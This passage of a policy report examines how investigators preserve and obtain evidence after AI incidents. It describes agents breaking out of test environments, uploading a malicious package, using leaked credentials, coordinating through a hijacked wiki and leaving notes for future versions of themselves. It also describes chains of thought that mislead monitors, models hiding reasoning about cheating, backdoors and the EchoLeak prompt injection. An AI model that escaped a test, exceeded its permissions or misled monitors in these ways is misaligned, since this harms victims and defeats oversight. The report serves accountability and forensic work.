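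OpenAI has zero-retention agreements with some business customers and never logs their inputs or outputs, so ordering it to stop deleting them would preserve nothing. An investigator would have to rely on whatever the customer and the victim had kept, plus the developer's records of the model itself. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in these cases. They suggest limiting who qualifies for zero retention, which could at least reduce misuse.

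Another option is to let the developer keep no records and require the customer to keep its own logs. The AI Act does something similar for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. These rules cover only high-risk systems, so they may be postponed and do not apply to most general chatbots.

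The 30-day periods are promises to customers about their data. The July 2026 break-in began in OpenAI's own tests, which involved no customer chats that it had promised to erase. Developers could keep the logs of such tests much longer with little harm to anyone's privacy, as long as they secured any passwords and working attacks in them.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

The best-known preservation dispute in AI arose in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep any of those chats without an order.

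On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The law firm Duane Morris calls this approach "Preservation Now, Arguments Later" in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

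The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary use of the API, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero retention.

OpenAI objected that indefinite retention broke its promises to users and went far beyond what the case needed. The order required OpenAI to keep the chats but not to hand them to anyone, and OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. According to Slashdot, one user told the court that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program", which overstates its effect. The complaint about broken promises is more convincing, because people had typed sensitive things into ChatGPT believing that they could erase them.

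Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If those users deleted their chats, the remaining ones would understate the infringement. This reasoning applies even more to serious harm, since someone who has used a model to plan an attack has a strong reason to delete the conversation.

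The order ended by agreement on October 9, 2025, when the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving newly deleted data, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified.

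The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting data. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in an agreed sample of 20 million because the originals were gone. They also claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply, but that is hard to reconcile with the October agreement they signed, which refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI may still have deleted some data while it kept those tables.

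In the motion, the publishers also object to how OpenAI stored its logs. They say the company keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, and that it compressed tens of billions of conversations after the lawsuit began. OpenAI had told the court that retrieving records from that storage would be slow and expensive. A preservation duty should therefore require companies to keep records in searchable form.

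### Letters and notices

Investigators can sometimes get evidence preserved without a court order. On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the break-in at Hugging Face and asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These include everything about the intrusion and the unreleased model, any earlier unauthorised access by its agents, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. The attorneys general warned that failure to act could lead to spoliation sanctions, which courts impose for losing or destroying evidence.

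The letter is a request, but OpenAI would have been unwise to ignore it, because US courts expect a company that reasonably anticipates a lawsuit to suspend routine deletion. Most of its categories cover "all materials relating in any way" to a subject. Such broad wording is easier to defend in a preservation letter than in a demand for access, since nobody outside the company reads the material yet, but it is vague for the engineers who have to comply. A list of the model versions, test runs and dates to copy would have been more useful, though the attorneys general may not have known enough to write one.

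The letter came 13 days after OpenAI's public statement and more than two months after the first warning signs. If OpenAI had been deleting its test logs after 30 days, all logs from before July 4 would already have been gone when the letter arrived.

The United Kingdom has a faster procedure for child deaths. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death can give Ofcom, the communications regulator, the child's details and the names of relevant online services. Ofcom's *Data Preservation Notices* (2025) explains that since September 30, 2025, the regulator has then had to order regulated services to keep the child's data. Outer Temple's *Enhanced Information Gathering Powers for Coroners in Child Death Investigations* adds that a notice lasts a year, with a possible six-month extension, and that deliberately deleting the data is a crime. The coroner does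 not first have to show that a service contributed to the death.

This still depends on a coroner thinking to ask. Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which Parliament passed after a campaign by a bereaved mother, will change that. Coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death requires no investigation or they are satisfied that the child's data is irrelevant. The resulting notices will last six months instead of a year, because Parliament accepted shorter notices in exchange for many more of them. The new duty had not come into force by July 2026.

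It is unclear which AI chatbots these notices cover. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act covers sites where users share content with one another, including those with a built-in chatbot. A service where each person talks privately to a bot may not qualify. The 2026 act is also set to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). That would not necessarily make them subject to preservation notices. If the notices don't cover a chatbot linked to a death, records of the conversations could be lost.

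### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Data minimisation, a principle of European privacy law, requires a company to hold no more personal data than it needs for a stated purpose, and for no longer than necessary. This conflicts with the simplest way to protect evidence, which is to keep everything, since nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. The possibility that a chat might one day help an investigator is a weak purpose, because it would justify keeping every chat forever.

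Ezell and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. This protects most users well, but it works only if someone notices the incident before the period runs out. OpenAI began investigating the July break-in on July 19. With a 30-day default, a freeze on deletion that day would have saved logs back to June 19, but those of the warning signs in late May would already have been deleted. A freeze in late May would have saved both. The trigger for a freeze should therefore be even easier to establish than the trigger for a report, and an outsider's credible warning should be enough.

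They also suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent can make purchases or view weapons-related content. The evidence would then survive even if staff missed the early signs. But some of these risks involve very private conversations. If developers kept conversations about suicide longer than conversations about cooking, they would reduce privacy for the users a leak could hurt most.

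Long retention makes sense for internal tests and for agents with powerful tools, where the developer can identify the risk from the setting without reading anyone's conversations. For ordinary chats, a short default retention period with a quick freeze on deletion is better, provided the freeze can be narrow. The UK notices are narrow because they concern one child, and in most incident investigations the freeze could likewise be limited to an account, a test run or a model version.

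The Times order was so broad partly because OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it could not pick out conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. The publishers now say this was false. If developers had to be able to suspend deletion for a particular account, model or period, and to show a regulator that they could, a court would have much less reason to order a developer to keep everyone's deleted chats.

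## Matching the evidence requested to the question asked

Once a company has preserved its records, investigators should usually start by requesting the least sensitive evidence that could answer their question, and request more only if that doesn't answer it. A narrow request is quicker to meet and harder to contest, and it exposes fewer secrets if the evidence leaks.

METR (2026) ranks the information it handles by sensitivity. Published data comes lowest, followed by unpublished outputs of public models. Outputs of private models rank higher, as does any hidden chain of thought. The top level includes details of how a company designs and trains its models. So a public model's transcript is more sensitive if it includes the hidden reasoning, and training records are more sensitive still. The ranking mostly concerns companies' secrets, so investigators have to judge users' privacy separately.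 For example, a low-ranked chat with a public model could contain somebody's medical history.

### Three families of causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and link each type to the records that could reveal it. They use "cognitive" to mean visible mistakes in handling a task, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

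| Family | What can go wrong | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Bad training data or human feedback; side effects of a training method; a faulty system prompt or faulty scaffolding | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documents, change logs, code |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task; a broken tool or one with too many permissions; false or malicious information | User's requests, material the agent read, tool records |
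| Cognitive errors | The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice badly | Written reasoning, answers and actions |

The activity log records the agent's reasoning, answers and actions, which are relevant to all three families, so it is nearly always the first thing to request. The other records are more specialised. For example, a tool's error messages help with contextual factors but reveal little about training.

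In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the system prompt. To check this explanation, an investigator would need the old and new prompts, the date of the change, and a way to run the model with each prompt. Requesting training data would make sense only if Grok also raised the subject under the old prompt.

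Causes from several families can also combine. EchoLeak, the 2025 email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a plausible cause in each family. The scaffolding did not catch the malicious instruction going in or the confidential data coming out. An attacker could send text to an inbox that Copilot read. The model obeyed that text, whether or not it identified the text as coming from an outsider. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information what the scaffolding's limits were, which kinds of email would trigger the failure, or whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

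An investigator could test whether Copilot mistook the emailed instruction for its user's by rerunning the incident with the email clearly labelled as external. If Copilot still followed the instruction, confusion about who wrote it would be a poor explanation.

The framework barely covers the company's own staff. Ezell and colleagues draw on methods for studying human error, including one from aviation that covers supervision and organisational processes, but their table of evidence omits interviews, internal messages and records of who saw an alert. Transcripts could not fully explain why testing at OpenAI resumed after the security problem of July 5.

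### What each level of access can prove

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* follows three investigators through an invented case involving an AI financial assistant. An advisory firm uses the assistant, which is built on another company's model. It reads client histories and a store of documents, and can make transactions if automatic checks allow them. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt the model after its main training), planted a false document, or hidden instructions in something the assistant read. A model update or weak transaction checks could also be to blame.

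The regulator starts with black-box access. It has the harmful outputs and can study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. This evidence can show that the assistant systematically favoured the product, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in the text it had processed. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

With grey-box access, the firm can compare prompts, retrieved documents, tool records and the results of the transaction checks. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the checks ran as configured. These findings get medium confidence and make some explanations less likely, although a check can run as configured and still be too weak.

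The provider has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. This finding gets high confidence, which seems generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves call such techniques "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality", because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider is also investigating itself, and its finding is believable partly because it reflects badly on the provider. If it had blamed the firm's documents instead, the regulator would have had good reason to ask for the underlying evidence.

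The regulator could improve on its low-confidence finding without getting everything the provider has. It could start with the firm's logs, then ask the provider to run the old version of the model on the same inputs with the suspect material removed. If the old version still promoted the product, the regulator could ask for the fine-tuning examples. It might never need the much larger set of data from the model's main training.

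These confidence grades apply to explanations of why the assistant misbehaved. An authentic transcript can establish what it told a particular client, even if no one has seen the weights.

Some outsiders have less than black-box access. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects cases in which people found traces of agents on the public internet. One entry from October 2026 describes possible agents searching historical newspapers through a service called urlquery, and lists the model and operator as unknown. An investigator in that position would have to identify the operator before asking for logs.

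### When running the model is enough

An agent's harmful action does not by itself show that the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point and adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

Experts disagree in a similar way about the hacking incidents of 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes one who emphasises the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised, which suggests a persistent tendency. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the first expert emphasises context and Hobbhahn emphasises the system. A transcript alone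 can rarely distinguish between these explanations, because it records one agent in one environment.

Running the model again with one thing changed can help show why it acted as it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute varies a model's environment and measures how often the model takes unsanctioned actions. Suppose an agent deleted messages about restricting it. If it stops doing so when its instructions are clearer, the original instructions were probably ambiguous. If it deletes them more often when its goals conflict with its operators', misalignment becomes a better explanation.

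Anthropic, the maker of Claude, changed its explanation of a real incident after experiments of this kind. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A machine that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

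Anthropic later reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of reruns, which rose to 88% when researchers added evidence that it was. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Telling it explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

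The researchers also showed each of the model's tool results in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and its reasoning biased towards continuing the task. The company had the full chain of thought in July and still reached a much more reassuring conclusion then.

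The researchers also reran the other two incidents. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking, so the original transcript alone makes its judgement look better than it was. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have done more to prevent that incident than the one involving Mythos 5.

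Running different models in the same environment helps too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The environment cannot explain that difference. The comparison doesn't show how any of these models would behave on the real internet, however, since the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Reruns from the middle of a transcript have another weakness, because a model may simply continue the misbehaviour already in the transcript.

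For these experiments, investigators would need the exact model without its usual safeguards, the full transcript, and a way to edit the transcript and let the model continue from it. Ordinary customers may not get this much access, but investigators would not need to inspect the weights. The usual division of access into black, grey and white box is a poor guide here because it mostly classifies what an investigator can collect. An investigator who can rerun the right model may learn more about a cause than one who has every log but cannot run anything.

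### How far to trust the written reasoning

The Mythos 5 incident is good evidence that a chain of thought can mislead. Although Anthropic did not find that the model was knowingly lying, the model's account varied with its apparent audience. When researchers presented a follow-up question as a private note, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read chains of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

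Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide that reasoning. Before relying on a chain of thought, investigators should ask whether the developer's training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there. The developer can answer from its training documents without handing over any training data.

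*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that investigators should treat everything a potentially adversarial agent produces as untrusted, including its actions and transcripts. Rein adds that current systems still seem bad at hiding their misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. For now, the chain of thought is therefore useful for finding hypotheses, which an investigator can test against reruns and against records the agent could not alter, such as network logs or the victim's server records.

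### Training data and staff

METR drew up a list of what outside researchers might need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR's *Updates* page dates to July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would require the ability to:

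- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- reconstruct the relevant incidents from complete transcripts or the original test environments;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with classifiers, which are AI models instructed to flag a described behaviour.

For the deepest questions, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

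The list is long because METR wants to answer ambitious questions about whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Transcripts are the obvious evidence for collusion, and reruns can help show what the agents might have done in other circumstances. Only the question about training requires training records. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

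A request for "complete transcripts" is hard to satisfy because someone has to decide which transcripts are relevant. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. The company noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this flagged and found no further cases as severe. An investigator could not read 481 million transcripts, so instead of requesting copies of them all, the investigator should ask how the company searched, have it run additional searches, and check samples of the transcripts it ruled out.

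The same method works for training data. The company could run the investigator's classifier and return counts and selected examples. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found instances in records of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. But the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment exercises to this stage did reduce biased reasoning in a separate test. Deep access to training may therefore help to fix a problem even if it never leads to a satisfactory explanation.

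The period a request covers can matter as much as its depth. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents behind the July break-in, concentrating mostly on July 7 to 13. Evidence from that week can show how the agents coordinated, but an investigator would need older records to find out whether training had encouraged them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places the origin of the incident much earlier in development, where tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. An investigator who wants to know when a behaviour appeared needs to run earlier checkpoints as well as the version that caused the harm.

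Staff interviews answer different questions, such as who saw a warning, what they thought it meant and why they carried on. They could also save a lot of searching, because an engineer may know which test changed or where the relevant logs are. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators, which matters because interviews are of little use if staff cannot answer.

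### When investigators need the weights

Examining a model's internals makes sense when reruns cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. The clearest example is a backdoor, where someone has trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase. An investigator could run the model thousands of times without using that phrase. Checking the weights and fine-tuning data might reveal the backdoor, though the attacker may have designed it to evade inspection. Investigators might also need to examine internals to judge whether a model's statements match its internal state.

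Such evidence is still difficult to interpret. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which turn parts of a model's internal calculations into words or scores. These weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. One of the tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The reruns contributed more to the new explanation than the interpretability tools did.

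Investigators should almost never need to take away a copy of the weights. They can examine the model's internals on the company's premises or through a controlled interface, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. If they doubt that the company is running the right version, they can compare the hash of the weights with one recorded at the time of the incident. A copy might be justified if the company were about to close or had already tampered with evidence, and even then an independent custodian could hold it. Models whose weights are already public are an exception, though their training data may still be secret.

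The table gives a starting request for each common question. "More" means more intrusive evidence, which investigators should request only if the condition in the last column holds.

| Question | Minimum evidence | When more is justified |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Activity log of the affected runs, checked against the victim's or network records | The records conflict or have gaps: request raw system logs and neighbouring runs |
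| Did its instructions or something it read cause the behaviour? | System prompt, user's requests, retrieved material and tool records | Several causes remain plausible: rerun the exact model, changing one at a time |
| Did the scaffolding fail? | Scaffolding logs and change history | The logs show a failure but not its cause: inspect the code |
| Would the agent do it again, or do something worse? | Ability to run the exact model in a similar environment | The behaviour may have begun earlier: run previous checkpoints |
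| Does the written reasoning explain the action? | Chain of thought, plus reruns with edited evidence | Reruns contradict the reasoning and the harm is serious: examine internals under controlled access |
| Did training encourage the behaviour? | Training documents and a classifier search that the company runs | The search finds a likely cause and the repair depends on it: retrain without that data, on a smaller scale if possible |
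| Did someone tamper with the model? | Hash of the deployed weights, compared with the approved version | The hashes differ, or the approved version may contain a backdoor: inspect weights and fine-tuning data |
| Why did the company not prevent or stop it? | Alerts, relevant internal messages and interviews with the staff responsible | Accounts conflict, or point to earlier decisions: widen the dates and the people covered |

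## How regulators and attorneys general compel disclosure

Investigators need the legal power to demand evidence even when companies must report incidents, because a company writing a report chooses which facts to include and how to describe them. An authority with this power chooses what evidence to request, and a company that refuses risks a fine or a court order. The European Union has created such powers specifically for AI. US laws on AI incidents mostly require only reports, so state attorneys general have demanded evidence under older laws against deceiving consumers.

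### Evidence powers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives national authorities the power to investigate high-risk systems and the European Commission the power to investigate general-purpose models.

Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give a national market surveillance authority full access to its documentation and to the datasets it used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority's work requires. The authority can get this access remotely. Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons, the code must be necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority must already have tried checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The law sensibly requires investigators to exhaust less intrusive evidence first, but source code may not always be more sensitive than training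 data. A hiring system's training data might include thousands of people's job applications, while its code might be quite ordinary.

Authorities may have to wait to use Article 74. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. They would instead apply by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal did not postpone Article 74 itself, but an authority can hardly demand a high-risk system's datasets until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

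The powers over general-purpose models matter more for incidents like the July 2026 break-in. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. The Act does not mention transcripts, but "additional information" should cover them if the Commission can link them to one of the provider's duties. For example, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and transcripts of agents escaping a test would help show whether a provider had done so.

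If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That probably allows investigators to rerun an incident, though the Act does not specifically entitle them to the exact version involved or to have its safeguards removed.

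The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. A provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are standing powers, not strictly a conditional disclosure duty, because the Commission can use them after an incident without showing that anybody was harmed. Neither article mentions compulsory interviews with staff or unannounced inspections, so the Commission might find it hard to learn why employees ignored an alert.

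Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They must request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it. A company can therefore object to a request as excessive but can't refuse one merely because the answer contains a trade secret.

### The report on the German wiki

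OpenAI has filed an incident report with the European Commission about the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents occupied the dormant site for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed in September 2026 that the Commission had received the report, but would not say when.

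Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The agents used the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI publicly confirmed this on September 5, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported on time.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the episode. It has signed the Code of Practice, but TNW points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki posts, so it is not obvious that any of the Code's deadlines applied. The models behind these agents may not yet have been on the market, which would put them outside Article 55. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether they were on the market.

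The Commission could use Article 91 to ask which models the agents ran on, who at OpenAI knew about the wiki and when, and what the transcripts show. If OpenAI answered that the models were unreleased and therefore outside the Act, the Commission should at least be able to demand enough information to check, because otherwise a provider could avoid an investigation just by claiming an exemption.

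Regnier said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take, and that the Commission remains in close contact with OpenAI. The Commission had announced no enforcement action when TNW reported this. Outside researchers had discovered the wiki before the Commission confirmed any report, so the basic facts were already public. The Commission would learn much more from the transcripts.

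### Why attorneys general used consumer-protection law

The US state reporting laws give authorities much less information, because they require little more than a date and a brief summary. The FRONTIER bill, as introduced in Congress, has similar requirements and would not give the officials who receive the reports power to subpoena documents.

This is an odd omission, because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary should therefore also be able to ask for the model's logs. Without that power, the finding would have to be based on companies' reports, audits and whatever else people volunteered.

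State attorneys general already had the power to compel disclosure. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can generally demand documents while investigating a possible violation, before suing. They had used these laws against OpenAI before the July break-in. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to users, including children. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes the case as the first such suit by a state. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had jointly subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users.

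Consumer-protection law lets an attorney general ask for evidence on a reasonable suspicion that the company misled its customers, without first establishing a "critical safety incident". But it also directs the investigation towards what the company promised and knew. An attorney general could win a case by proving that OpenAI exaggerated its monitoring, without finding out why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

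### The Alabama subpoena

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on August 20, 2026, about two and a half weeks after it and 14 other states had asked the company to preserve evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests, which OpenAI had to answer by 10 a.m. on September 14. Six of them repeat the wording of the states' earlier letter almost exactly, according to TNW's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Alabama therefore used the broad wording of a preservation request to demand that OpenAI hand over the material.

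Some of the requests are reasonably specific. One requires OpenAI to identify every network, account and system involved in the break-in, and another requires a description of the safety measures used in the test. Others are much broader, such as Request 7, which covers all materials relating to the unreleased model. The subpoena's definition of a document, taken from the federal rules of evidence, includes numbers set down in any form, so the model's weights arguably count. The instructions also call for all earlier versions of each document, which could mean every checkpoint.

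Alabama probably did not intend to collect model weights. Its subpoena's instructions are designed for office paperwork. OpenAI must convert most documents to images of letter-size pages and deliver everything on CDs, DVDs or external hard drives. It must also confirm that the files are free of computer viruses, which could be difficult for transcripts in which an agent writes working attacks. The subpoena has no rules on encrypting or storing the drives or limiting who in Alabama may read them, although anyone who found a lost drive could obtain those attacks. OpenAI has some room to negotiate, because the state wants to be consulted before the company produces audio, video and less common types of data.

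Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with no limit on dates. Alabama has a good reason to ask, because if staff warned that the test environment was insecure, their warnings would show what the company knew, and those staff would be useful witnesses. The 15 states had also asked OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing.

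But the request would make OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics, most of whom had nothing to do with the July test. Employees might raise fewer concerns if doing so put their names in a government file. They may already be nervous because the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators (cited in Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

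A narrower subpoena could ask for the following instead.

| Subject | What Alabama requested | A narrower request |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | All documents relating to it or to the testing that led to it | Transcripts of the runs that reached Hugging Face, the configuration of the test, and security alerts from late May to July 21 |
| The unreleased model | All materials relating to it | Documents sufficient to show its version, its safeguards and its results in earlier hacking tests; any examination of the model on OpenAI's premises |
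| Staff concerns | The names of everyone who raised a concern about any model testing, and all related documents | Concerns about this test raised before July 21, identifying staff by role; names only of those whom investigators want to interview |
| Other incidents | All documents relating to any other unauthorised access by a model or agent | A list with the date, model, affected system and means of discovery; documents only for the incidents the state selects |
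| Safety policies | All materials relating to any policy on safe evaluation, or to concerns about the lack of one | The policies in force in July 2026 and the approvals for this test |

Alabama already used this approach in Request 10, which asks only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the damage from the break-in. The company can satisfy such a request with a few good records instead of searching every mailbox for messages that mention the subject.

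One reason to start broadly is that the state does not know which records exist, and a company could leave out anything relevant that a precise request failed to name. Asking for lists first would solve much of this problem. Once Alabama had a list of other incidents, it could demand the transcripts of the worrying ones.

None of the subpoena's 16 requests is specifically for OpenAI's marketing or its statements to customers about safety, the obvious material to compare with internal records in a consumer-protection case. According to TNW, none of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers either.

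Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, who signed the subpoena and leads the investigation, said that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". She said the state mainly wanted OpenAI to be honest about what it did wrong and how it would fix it (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Demanding every document about an unreleased model is a slow way to get that explanation. A sworn account of the incident, with records supporting each claim, would be easier to produce and check.

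### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California announced a formal investigation of the break-in and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). By then the investigation had many other incidents to consider. Duball reports that OpenAI said on September 30 it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models.

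California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing selected incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations and withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knew about.

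If that description is accurate, OpenAI gave California little it could use to check the company's account, because communications with outsiders are a poor substitute for transcripts, alerts and internal messages. However, these are the state's claims in a lawsuit it filed only about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. Companies often produce documents in stages and negotiate over what to include. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

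The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct endangering the community. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. The state also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has kept the full extent of the violations unknown. It therefore sued without much of the evidence it sought, but the lawsuit gives it another way to get that evidence, through discovery supervised by a judge.

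The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is also investigating. On October 14 it sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The same person said the agency planned to compel top executives to testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

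Including marketing lets the FTC compare what the companies knew with what they told their customers. Documents that the FTC compels companies to produce are exempt under federal law from public-records requests, which gives companies less reason to withhold sensitive records. Neither the FTC nor the two companies have said publicly what the companies have produced.

### When a subpoena is unreasonable

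The US Constitution protects companies against unreasonable demands, but the government can easily meet the standard for an administrative subpoena. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to show probable cause to believe the company broke the law. The Court confirmed in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that a company must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being punished for refusing.

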